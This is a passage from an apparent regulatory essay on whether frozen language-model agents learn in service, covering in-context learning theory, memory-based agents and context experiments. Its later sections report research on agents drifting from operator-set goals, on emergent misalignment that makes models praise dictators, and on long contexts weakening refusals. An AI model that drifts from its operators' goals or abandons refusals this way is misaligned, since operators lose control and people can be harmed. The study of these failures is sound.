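Shen and colleagues object to the claim that pretrained language models learn from their context by gradient descent. They separate two easily confused hypotheses. The first is that some transformer weights make in-context learning on a given task equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that ordinary language-model training produces such weights. The constructions and the small experiments support the first hypothesis, but Shen and colleagues argue that this evidence offers little support for the second.

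Their first argument is that the construction of von Oswald and colleagues requires implausible weights. For a model with vectors as long as those of LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023, it would need key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero. The real matrices are far less sparse. One of the constructed matrices also contains the number of examples in the prompt, and it is unclear how fixed weights could contain a number that changes from prompt to prompt.

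Shen and colleagues also point to the order of the examples. A gradient step on a batch adds up the examples' contributions, so their order makes no difference, whereas language models often answer differently when the examples in the prompt are shuffled. Variants of gradient descent that take the examples one at a time do depend on order, but in their tests LLaMA-7B's in-context learning was considerably more sensitive to it than these variants were.

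Finally, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples of a classification task, either in the prompt or as training data for actual gradient descent, and compared the words to which each version gave the highest probability. Predictions from two prompts with the same examples in different orders were more similar than predictions from a prompt and a retrained model. Retraining also needed far more data. In sorting news articles by topic, accuracy was 42% after retraining on eight examples and 69% after retraining on 512, which they describe as comparable to what in-context learning achieves with fewer examples.

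If a language model contains a smaller model that it adjusts internally, nobody knows where that smaller model is, so the researchers could retrain only the whole model or a few plausible parts of it. They therefore call the equivalence an open hypothesis and don't claim to have refuted it.

The critique is persuasive about the mechanism, but it gives the parameter reading only limited support. An applicant could cite it to show that the assistant doesn't run a hidden training algorithm when it reads its notes. But the critique assumes that examples in the context change the outputs, and it finds that their order matters too. This makes the developer's task harder, because testing an agent with a given set of stored rules may not be enough if the scaffold could put the same rules into the context in another order.

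### Context written as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning without training* that the effect of a context on a transformer block (an attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it) can be reproduced exactly by changing the feed-forward weights. Their argument requires neither linear attention nor a particular kind of prompt.

The derivation is short. Let a be the vector that the attention layer passes on when the model receives a query without the context, and a + δ the vector it passes on with the context. The feed-forward layer begins by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix W. To get the same result without the context, one needs a change ΔW such that

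(W + ΔW) a = W (a + δ)

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves ΔW a = Wδ. One solution, as long as a is not zero, is

ΔW = (Wδ) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying this matrix by a gives Wδ, as required, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖². The matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row, so it has rank one. Of all the matrices that solve the equation, it has the smallest sum of squared entries.

Real transformers also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. With these, the identity also requires a change to the biases, which are constants that the layer adds to its output. Dherin and colleagues checked this version on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the block outputs agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result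 to every position in the text and to later blocks, and also tests it on linear regression.

The equivalence between reading a context and changing the weights is too general to refute the parameter reading, even though it seems to imply that a model that reads its notes has had its weights changed. The derivation doesn't depend on examples, a task or training, and attention only supplies the two vectors. The same algebra holds whenever the input to a matrix changes. For example, if a passing cloud darkens the picture from a landing aid's camera, a rank-one change to the first weight matrix, applied to the earlier picture, would have had the same effect, but nobody would call this learning.

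Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. They also show that, as the model reads the context token by token, the successive changes to W can be written as steps of gradient descent. They explain that this form is "an algebraic consequence of the additive structure of the weight updates". Any sequence of additions to a matrix can be written that way if one can choose a new error function at each step.

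The change also differs from query to query, because the formula contains a, which depends on the query. Let W be the two-by-two identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Suppose one query gives a = (1,0) and the context adds δ = (0,1). The ΔW for this query has a 1 in the lower left corner and zeros elsewhere, so W + ΔW turns (1,0) into (1,1), as required. Suppose a second query gives a = (0,1) and the context again adds (0,1), so the result should be (0,2). With the first ΔW, W + ΔW leaves (0,1) unchanged, so the second query needs a different ΔW, with its 1 in the lower right corner.

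The identity does not prove that frozen models learn. Ordinary online learning produces one set of new weights that applies to every later input, whereas the identity gives a separate hypothetical set for each input, and the hardware never computes any of them.

Dherin and colleagues have better evidence in two of their experiments. In the first, they compared the implied weight changes with those produced by actual training on the same regression examples. The two reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. In the second, they looked for one fixed weight change that could replace a context across many queries. They fitted it to as many as 100 queries and tested it on 100 others. The more queries they used for fitting, the closer the patched model came to the original model with its context. In that case the context acted much like a single lasting change of weights.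 However, the model was a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, so Shen's objection about small models applies too.

### State that consists of weights

The parameter reading requires a clear distinction between a model's weights, which are set during training, and its state, which the model computes and carries forward as it runs. The distinction is easy to draw in a standard transformer, where the state consists of the keys and values of all the tokens so far and grows with the text.

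In linear attention it is less easy. The output Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) can be rearranged as (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q, so the layer doesn't need to keep the separate tokens. It can keep one matrix S, update it with each new token and multiply it by the query:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

outputₜ = Sₜ qₜ

In the example with two data points, S is (2,−1), exactly the W that gradient descent produced. This matrix is the layer's state, and it is also what a statistician would call the fitted weights of a linear model. Jürgen Schmidhuber described networks of this kind in 1992. They have slow weights set by training and fast weights that the network rewrites as data come in. Von Oswald and colleagues cite later work showing that linear attention is equivalent to such a system.

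Simple addition is a poor way to store corrections. If a third example (1,0)→3 arrives to replace (1,0)→2, adding it gives S = (5,−1), and the layer now predicts 5 for (1,0). The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, first checks what S already predicts and then stores only the error:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − β (Sₜ₋₁kₜ − vₜ) kₜᵀ

The existing prediction is 2 and the error is −1, so with β = 1, S becomes (3,−1) and the layer predicts 3. This update is exactly one gradient step on the squared error ½‖Sk − v‖². A layer that uses this update trains a small linear model as it processes its input, and some recent language-model designs contain such layers.

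Other designs make the small model more powerful. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced test-time training layers, whose state is itself a small model, either linear or a two-layer neural network. Each incoming piece of text triggers a gradient step on that inner model. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni) gave a language model a neural network as its long-term memory. Gradient steps update this memory, with larger changes for more surprising input, and a forgetting mechanism gradually clears old content. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz and colleagues, 2025) went further by treating a whole model as a set of learning problems inside one another, each updated at its own rate.

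In these designs, θ as used here stays frozen after release. It includes the instructions for updating the inner model, but not the inner model's current weights. Yet the inner weights of a test-time training layer arguably fit EASA's definition of online learning, because they are model parameters updated with data acquired during operation. If EASA counts them, it would have to explain why it doesn't count the matrix S in linear attention, which each new token also updates. But excluding them would let a developer put an ordinary online learner inside a larger frozen model and call the learner's weights "state".

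The technical steps of freezing a model also don't guarantee that it stops learning. An engineer could remove every gradient from the software, as EASA describes, and the layer would still take a gradient step at each token, because the delta rule above needs only multiplication, addition and subtraction.

Persistence is a sensible distinction for a regulator to make, because a change that disappears after one flight is easier to contain than one that accumulates over a year. A defender of the parameter reading could use it to separate weights, which survive a restart, from the inner state, which designers usually reset at the start of each new text. But this classifies stored information by how long it lasts, and Monday's rule also survives a restart. It would be odd to count a persistent matrix of numbers as learning but exempt a persistent sentence that has the same effect on the assistant's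 plans.

Some methods do change the stored weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, in which the model writes training material from new information and ordinary training on that material then updates its weights. If an operator ran this in service, it would be online learning on either reading.

Suppose the airline had two assistants, and after Monday's conversation one saved the rule as a note while the other trained itself on the rule as SEAL does. Both might defer the smoke detector on Friday, but under the parameter reading only the second one learned. The airline can read and delete the note, while retraining can alter answers to unrelated questions and is much harder to undo selectively. These are good reasons to regulate the two assistants differently, but they concern how easily someone can inspect and reverse a change, not whether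 the assistant learned.

### A fixed response to every history

A more general argument that frozen models don't learn applies to any architecture. Once θ and the scaffold are fixed, so is the system's response to every possible history of inputs. On the day of release, it was already fixed that the assistant would defer the smoke detector after hearing Monday's correction. Monday's conversation selected one of many predetermined responses without changing anything in the system.

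Von Oswald and colleagues similarly treat the original training of their models as learning how to learn, and say that learning a particular task afterwards "corresponds to simply evaluating the model". Someone who already accepts the parameter reading could take this to confirm that the second stage isn't really learning.

But the argument also applies to systems that everyone agrees do learn. Consider a model that trains itself in service. It starts with weights θ₀, and a fixed rule R updates the weights after each new piece of data d:

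θₜ = R(θₜ₋₁, dₜ)

Applying the rule repeatedly makes θₜ a function of θ₀ and the data alone:

θₜ = R(R(… R(θ₀, d₁) …, dₜ₋₁), dₜ)

The developer fixed θ₀ and R before release, which also fixed the response to every possible history. (If the rule makes random choices, the response is a fixed probability distribution, as it is for a language model.) By the same reasoning, this system would learn nothing in service and would only evaluate a large predetermined function. But it is the textbook case of online learning, which EASA excludes, so if this reasoning exempted it, the exclusion would apply to no system.

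An online learner starts at W = 0 with a step size of 1 and trains on the two data points from earlier. After (1,0)→2 it changes W to (2,0), and after (0,1)→−1 it changes W to (2,−1). It then predicts 1 for (1,1). The frozen attention layer, given the same examples, also predicts 1, so someone who saw only inputs and outputs could not tell which of the two had changed its weights.

A frozen model with a limited context length has finitely many possible histories, so a developer could test them all in principle. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different contexts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to test in practice. An online learner on a digital computer also has finitely many possible states, so finiteness does not distinguish the two. Deleting the frozen model's memory restores the original assistant, but a backup copy of θ₀ restores an online learner just as well.

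A better answer is that original training exposes a language model to a huge variety of contexts, which gives its developer some grounds for predicting how it will respond to new ones. A developer who applies a generic training rule to live data has no such evidence. This may well be true of particular systems, but it supports a claim about how much testing each kind of system needs. By the same reasoning, an online learner whose developer had tested its update rule on thousands of realistic histories would be easier to predict than a language model that nobody had tested with a full memory.

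The reply to the fixed-function argument shows that a system can learn even if its response to every history is fixed, but not that every system whose output depends on its history learns. A thermostat that remembers its last setting has output that depends on its history. So does a Kalman filter, which estimates an aircraft's position from past and present sensor readings and which regulators have long known how to approve. A system that learns must differ from these in some other way, which the mathematics doesn't specify.

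### The size of a change

Theory also provides little information about how large such changes are in practice, or how harmful. The rank-one identity gives the size of the implied weight change as ‖Wδ‖/‖a‖, but the effect on a decision also depends on how close the options were to begin with. A tiny change can reverse the choice between deferring a job and ordering the part if the assistant rates them almost equally, while a large change may have no effect if it rates one far above the other. Using the Bayesian formula to predict the effect of a stored note would require knowing every concept in a language model and its probability, and nobody can list them. Garg and colleagues measured errors precisely, but on random vectors, where all mistakes are equally serious. None of these results covers a decision like the one about a smoke detector with a three-day limit, so finding out how often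 a note like Monday's changes such a decision requires running the model with the note and without it.

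## Experiments on how far context changes a frozen model

An experimenter can measure how context affects a frozen model by giving it the same task in two contexts and comparing the results. In the notation above, θ and x stay fixed while c varies. The main experiments here do this within a single session, so nothing in the context carries over to the next session.

Researchers have found three effects of context, each with a different consequence for approval. Examples in the context can teach a model a task it couldn't do before, which the developer is unlikely to have tested. They can also bring out a behaviour the model already had, which the developer may well have tested, but in other circumstances. Finally, performance can decline as a session gets longer, so short tests can overstate how well the model will work late in a long conversation.

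### Acquiring a task

To show that a model learned a task from its context, researchers need a task that it can't have learned in training. *MatheMagic* (2025) uses arithmetic with altered rules, which the model has to infer from up to 512 worked examples. Without examples, models score around 20%, because ordinary arithmetic still gives the right answer to about a fifth of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano improved steadily up to around 32 examples and then levelled off. Two very small models, with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters, showed no clear improvement.

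GPT-5's gains are hard to explain as recall, because the arithmetic it learned in training gives the wrong answer in four out of five cases. It must have inferred the new rule, at least in part, from the examples.

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments on this question. The experiment covered four language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, with up to 100 examples per prompt and 1.89 million predictions per model. The nine tasks included finding a pattern in a string of letters, checking whether a series of moves leads out of a maze, and calculating the balance left in a vending machine. De Wynter generated the data automatically, mostly from arbitrary symbols, so that a model's knowledge of language would help little.

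Accuracy rose with the number of examples and was usually highest with 50 to 100. In a task that involved completing a path through a maze, average accuracy for prompts without instructions rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100. Part of this gain came from learning the answer format, because de Wynter counted unreadable answers as wrong. But the models also learned from the examples themselves. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low but nearly matched the accuracy with sensible instructions as examples were added.

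The best average accuracy was 94% for finding the pattern but only 63% for checking a route out of the maze, although the same simple kind of automaton can do both. It was 16% on the vending-machine sum, where extra examples made almost no difference.

De Wynter judges these results by a strict standard, adapted from a framework that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. Under this standard, a learner has learned a task if its error very probably stays below a set limit, even on inputs from a different distribution than the examples. Accuracy fell as the test inputs moved away from the examples. With chain-of-thought prompts, which make the model write out its steps, the fall was on average about three and a half times as steep as with bare examples. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, but not a robust one.

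This standard is stricter than EASA's definition of generalisation, which assumes that operation resembles the training data. A regulator would still have reason to worry about the brittleness. Monday's rule worked on a case like the one the planner had corrected but failed on a different one, and an agent that learns this way is harder to approve than one that learns reliably.

Shuffling the examples made little difference to accuracy in de Wynter's tests, although Shen and colleagues had found that LLaMA-7B was sensitive to the order of a handful of examples. The order of an agent's stored rules may therefore matter less when there are many of them. De Wynter excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and expects them to do better but remain brittle.

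Adding examples does not help indefinitely. Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2024 that many more examples improved results on a range of problems, but de Wynter points out that their main results came from a single model. In *AdapShot* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a language task peaked at 78% with 256 examples and then declined. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports a sharp drop in performance beyond 900 examples, even in the larger models tested.

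The same work compares examples in the context with training on examples. Three examples in the context did as well as training on 5,000. Training on more data continued to improve the model, but adding more examples to the context eventually lowered its performance. This is a difficulty for the parameter reading, because adding context, which leaves θ unchanged, can affect performance as much as training, which that reading counts as learning.

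Some tasks show no clear effect. In *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), a test of mental imagery, OpenAI's o3 averaged 3.18 when all the items shared one context and 3.11 when each item had a fresh one, a difference well within chance.

### Selecting a known behaviour

Examples can also improve performance without teaching the task. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested 12 models, including GPT-3, on classification and multiple-choice questions. Performance barely fell when they replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, so that a favourable film review might be labelled "negative".

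A model that was learning the task from these examples should have failed. Min and colleagues conclude that the examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format to use. The models could apparently already classify, and the examples prompted them to do it.

Later work complicates this result. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) links in-context learning to model size. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) proposes that smaller models are more robust to noise because they concentrate on the most important features of the input, while larger models take in more features and are more easily distracted. If this holds for agents, replacing a model with a larger one could make a careless note in the context more influential.

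Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found in *Memorization in In-Context Learning* that prompts with examples usually brought out more data memorised in training than prompts without them. Where in-context learning improved performance, the improvement correlated very strongly with the amount of memorised data. This correlation makes scores on public benchmarks weak evidence that a model learned anything from its context, though it doesn't prove that recall caused the improvement.

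Experiments with a GPT-2 model in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* also suggest that in-context learning selects from what a model learned in training. The model did poorly on mathematical functions unlike those in its training, and behaved as if it were fitting a familiar function to the new examples. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) reach a similar conclusion from theory in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. Niu et al. (2025) take a middle position in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, arguing that in-context learning is more than memorisation but less than an independent symbolic algorithm.

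These findings are compatible with GPT-5's success at altered arithmetic. Models use what they already know when the examples point to it, and more capable models can also infer a rule when nothing they know fits. Random labels can distinguish the two. If the model still performs well with wrong labels, it was relying on what it knew. If its answers follow the wrong labels, it was taking the rule from the context. A developer could test the maintenance assistant the same way, by putting false rules in its context and counting how many plans follow them.

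A model may also be capable of behaviour that nobody wants. Training a well-behaved model on 6,000 examples of insecure code can make it praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces this to a pattern of internal activity that the model had before the training. When the researchers blocked the pattern during training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the pattern to the internal activity of a model without this training, the rate rose with the amount added, to as much as 45.4%.

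The weights never changed in that second test, so freezing them does not remove such behaviour. But the researchers altered the internal signals directly, and their result doesn't establish that text in the context can have the same effect. Text does pose a related risk, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests can become less likely to refuse as examples accumulate in a long context.

### Retrieved documents

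Agents in service mostly read text other than examples, such as the manual pages that the maintenance assistant mainly reads. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) compared eleven language models with and without retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They found that retrieval can make a model less safe, and that even a safe model given safe documents can produce unsafe answers.

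The finding about safe documents is the more troubling for an approval process. An airline could check every page of its manuals, and the developer could test the model thoroughly, without either learning how the model behaves with those manuals in its context. Filtering for harmful content would not solve this, because these documents contain none.

Testing a model with retrieval is also harder than testing the model alone. An and colleagues found that existing red-teaming methods, in which testers try to provoke unsafe answers, were less effective on models with retrieval. A system might therefore pass because the test was weak. Researchers are still developing better tests, and one new benchmark, *RAG-Safety-Bench*, appeared in September 2026.

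Retrieval alone is not learning on either reading. When the airline uploads a revised manual, the assistant's answers may change for as long as the manual is in use, but the change comes from the airline, not from the assistant's experience. It is a configuration change, like fitting a different part. Monday's rule did come from experience, but it reaches the model by the same route as the manual. The evidence on retrieval therefore also applies to an agent's own notes, at least as a warning that harmless-looking text can have harmful effects.

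### Losing performance over a conversation

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if a user gives the facts all at once or one at a time. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. The tasks were writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, describing tables and summarising documents. In the main condition, a second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In a control condition, the tested model received all the pieces as a list in a single message.

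Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower in the gradual conversations than with the original instruction. In the control condition the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting and rewording the instructions explains little of the loss.

Most of the drop in performance in conversations came from unreliability. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times. The 90th-percentile score fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but users could no longer count on it. Minimizing the randomness of the outputs made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini much more consistent in single messages but helped little in conversations.

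The researchers attribute the losses mainly to the models' own earlier answers. A model that answers too early has to guess the missing facts, and it then relies on that answer after the user has supplied them. They also tried repeating the facts, in two ways, on four of the tasks:

| What the model receives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
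| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, then all the pieces again at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In the last row, GPT-4o read every fact it needed in a single message at the end of each conversation, but it scored 14 points lower than when it read the same facts in a fresh context. The only difference was the earlier conversation, which contained no false information from the user.

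The simulated user always ends up supplying every fact and rarely behaves unexpectedly, so Laban and colleagues think the losses are probably larger in real conversations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute their explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models keep their ability but misjudge what the user intends, and report that a method based on this idea recovers much of the loss. For an approval, the cause matters less than the size of the loss, because under either explanation a test with complete instructions overestimates performance in conversation.

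Training can reduce the loss. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), researchers trained models to hold back an answer until they had the facts. The score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, rose from 44.7% to 71.7% on conversations that revealed the facts gradually. This training changes the weights, so a developer would have to do it before approval.

Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was weak at tracking changing facts. After a user had revised a price several times, the model reported an outdated one, which the researchers attribute to the old values in its own earlier replies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more reliable. *FailureScope* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 363 deliberately difficult conversations. On ten of these involving revised instructions and references to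 much earlier turns, the GPT and Claude models failed about 90% of the time, while DeepSeek-v3.2 succeeded on all ten. These results cover only conversations, so they can't be compared directly with the 39% drop.

Models also do worse with longer contexts when no conversation is involved. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn from material in the context and apply it. Most models solved about 25% to 35% of the tasks when the context was under 4,000 tokens and 5% to 10% when it was over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest contexts, with 16.2%. Longer contexts also contain more to learn, so the figures combine the effects of length and task difficulty.

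### Goal drift

Agents can run for much longer than an ordinary conversation, and over that time an agent may stop pursuing the goal its operator set. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The operator instructed the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock served both goals, so every purchase showed which one the agent was following.

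Their main measure compares two runs:

drift = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks that suit its goal in a baseline run without pressure, and φ_e is the same share in the test run. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. If the share rises, the drift counts as zero.

In one experiment, agents were told either to maximise profit or to cut emissions, and received news articles and emails that argued for the other goal but never ordered them to change. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit agents and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions agents. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift substantially in all four models.

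In a harder experiment, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a purchase that counted as drift, in 240 runs. Even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, it drifted only slightly, by failing to sell old stocks. In general, the agents were worse at selling stocks that no longer suited their goal than at choosing new ones.

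The researchers then tested whether context length caused the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift was much lower in nearly every case. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the agents were imitating their own past behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. Goal drift may therefore be more like selecting a known behaviour, based on examples the agent itself wrote into the context, than like a decline caused by length.

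The agents in these tests had only two goals to choose from, the pressure on them was unusually blunt, and the models are now old. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure alone, all of these kept to their goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

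Models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted from its goal. Menon and colleagues gave each model the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the goal. The effect was weaker in a second simulation, where agents ordered an emergency room queue and most models recovered fully.

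In another test, the researchers changed the operator's instructed goal from profit to emissions halfway through and left the earlier steps in the context. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. If the maintenance assistant behaved like this, it might keep following an airline's old rule on deferring repairs after the airline tightened that rule in the middle of a session.

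A quick test is unlikely to detect this weakness. Menon and colleagues also tested the models on a direct conflict between the operator's instructions and a user's message, and found that obeying the operator in this test poorly predicted resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B did fairly well on this test but drifted in several of the long runs. The researchers recommend running long simulations before deployment and closely monitoring what enters an agent's context.

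### Clearing the context

All these effects disappear when the operator clears the context, because the session did not change the weights θ. Once the context c is back to what it was at release, the model answers as it did then. GPT-5 stops using the altered arithmetic, and an agent that drifted towards profit starts again with only its original instructions.

On the parameter reading, none of these effects is learning. The behaviour reading requires a lasting change caused by experience in service, which the effects meet to different degrees. Acquiring a task comes closest, because the model can do something after reading the examples that it couldn't do before. Selecting a known behaviour also counts as a change caused by experience if the examples came from service, as Monday's correction did. A decline caused purely by length does not count, just as a planner who makes mistakes at the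 end of a long shift hasn't learned to make them. A model that repeats its own earlier errors comes closer to learning, because the content of its experience affects what it does.

If the assistant starts every job with a fresh context, these effects end with the job, and there is little reason to call them learning after approval, even on the behaviour reading. They are closer to a response to a long input, which the developer can test before release by running sessions as long as the operator will allow. The approval could then set a maximum session length.

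This answer depends on the operator ending the session. The only limit a frozen model sets on how long a context can last is the maximum length it can read. An agent that works in one session for a month can carry the effect of a correction for that whole time, which is longer than the four days Monday's rule needed to cause trouble. It would be strange to count the rule as learning because the assistant saved it in a file, but not count it if the same sentence had stayed in the context all week.

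Clearing the context doesn't undo what the agent has already done either. The simulated fund would still own the wrong stocks, and a bad maintenance plan would still be in the airline's scheduling database, where the agent might read it in a later session and take it as a precedent. Clearing also removes useful information, so planners would have to tell the assistant about the missing jack again every morning. Avoiding that repetition is a large part of the reason for giving an agent a persistent memory.

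## Experiments with agents that keep memories or rewrite their own tools

An agent with a persistent memory can start each task in a fresh context and still use what it stored during earlier tasks. To measure this effect, experimenters keep the model's weights θ fixed, give the agent a series of tasks, and compare it with a copy that stores nothing. Both need the same instructions and tools, because adding a memory usually also lengthens the prompt, and the longer prompt alone may explain part of any improvement.

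Two designs from 2023, Reflexion and Voyager, influenced many later ones. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) describes Reflexion as a design in which an agent reflects in words on its failures and uses the reflections to plan better. Voyager builds a growing library of skills as it plays the video game Minecraft. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) cites Voyager as an example of agents that improve a system in a loop.

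Reflexion still does well in recent tests. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) ran it with three open-weight models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science. After ten rounds of practice, it solved an average of 52.9% of new tasks, compared with 40.6% for ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting and keeps no memory.

### Notes that the model edits itself

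In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) had language models keep notes while working through a test. The model reads each problem together with the notes, then answers it. A second prompt then has the same model act as a curator, which judges the answer and adds, corrects or removes notes without being told whether the answer was right. In the notation used here, the curator is the update rule U, which is another call to the frozen model π_θ.

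The biggest effect came in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. GPT-4o solved 10 of 100 puzzles with an ordinary prompt, 19 with the cheat sheet's instructions but an empty sheet, and 99 with a version of the memory that also retrieved similar past problems. Early in the series it had written a short Python program that tries every combination, which it saved and reused from then on.

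Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same instructions as GPT-4o but kept doing the arithmetic by hand. It solved 12 puzzles without the cheat sheet and 14 with it. A developer could not have predicted from the memory's design which of the two models would change so much. A test of GPT-4o on release day would have measured a success rate of 19% at best, and that figure no longer held once the model had one saved program to use.

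The most useful control in the study gives the model the new instructions with an empty sheet, which shows how much of a gain occurs without memory. On a task of filling in the missing operators in equations, the new instructions alone raised GPT-4o's score from 50% to 88%, and memory added the last 12 points. Claude's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 23.3% to 50%, and half of that rise also occurred with the empty sheet.

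Memory sometimes lowered scores. GPT-4o scored 51.6% on engineering questions with an empty sheet and 44% with notes it accumulated along the way. When Suzgun and colleagues pasted in the whole history of earlier problems and answers, GPT-4o's score on the 2024 AIME exam fell from 20% to 13.3%, whereas curated notes raised it to 40%. Smaller models gained less, apparently because they had few correct solutions to save and filled their notes with wrong or incomplete ones.

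Suzgun and colleagues call their method "a flexible online-learning approach", but it isn't online learning by EASA's definition. An applicant could therefore deny that such a system learns online even though its designers publicly say it does. A regulator doesn't have to use terms the way researchers do, but this mismatch is a good reason for it to say which meaning it intends.

### Generate, reflect, curate

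A curator that rewrites all its notes after every task can also lose them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, tracked a Dynamic Cheatsheet memory on AppWorld, a benchmark of office and household tasks in simulated apps. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

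This is a single case, but it poses a problem for anyone deciding whether to approve such a system. The agent lost more than 99% of its notes between one task and the next during a routine update, with no software failure. A log that counted changes would have recorded this loss as one edit to one file.

Zhang and colleagues propose Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which avoids full rewrites of the memory by dividing the work among three roles. The generator attempts the task and marks which stored notes helped and which misled it. The reflector reads the record of the attempt and draws lessons from what went right or wrong, over several rounds if necessary. The curator turns these lessons into short, separate entries. Ordinary program code then merges the entries into the memory and removes duplicates, so the model cannot erase details by summarising the whole memory.

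Each entry has an identifier and two counters for how often the generator found it helpful or harmful. Monday's rule about deferring repairs would be one entry. Its "helpful" counter would go up every time the assistant deferred a reading light. Its "harmful" counter would go up on Friday only if the assistant received feedback that deferring the smoke detector was a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues used one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in all three roles. On AppWorld, the plain agent averaged 42.4% across four measures of success. They then tested ACE in two ways relevant to approval. In the first, the agent built its memory from training tasks and kept it unchanged during the test, as a developer could do before release. In the second, the agent started with a memory built the same way but kept updating it after every test task. Neither version had access to the correct answers.

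| | Plain agent | Memory unchanged during the test | Memory updated during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four measures | 42.4% | 57.2% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 63.7% | 75.0% | 69.6% |
| Harder tasks completed | 41.5% | 54.4% | 66.0% |

On average, most of the benefit came from a memory that a developer could have frozen and tested along with the weights. The agent did better on ordinary tasks with that frozen memory than with one that kept changing. On the harder tasks, however, continued updating added nearly 12 points, a gain that would have been lost in this experiment under a rule that froze memories at approval.

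The agent in AppWorld can see whether its code ran, which gives the reflector something to reason from. In finance tests where the correct answers weren't provided, accuracy in labelling items in financial reports fell from 70.7% to 67.3%, but accuracy on a task involving financial formulas rose from 67.5% to 78.5%. Dynamic Cheatsheet lost accuracy on both tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method depends on the quality of the feedback. An airline might not learn for months whether deferring a repair was sensible, so a maintenance assistant would often lack reliable feedback, as the agent labelling reports did.

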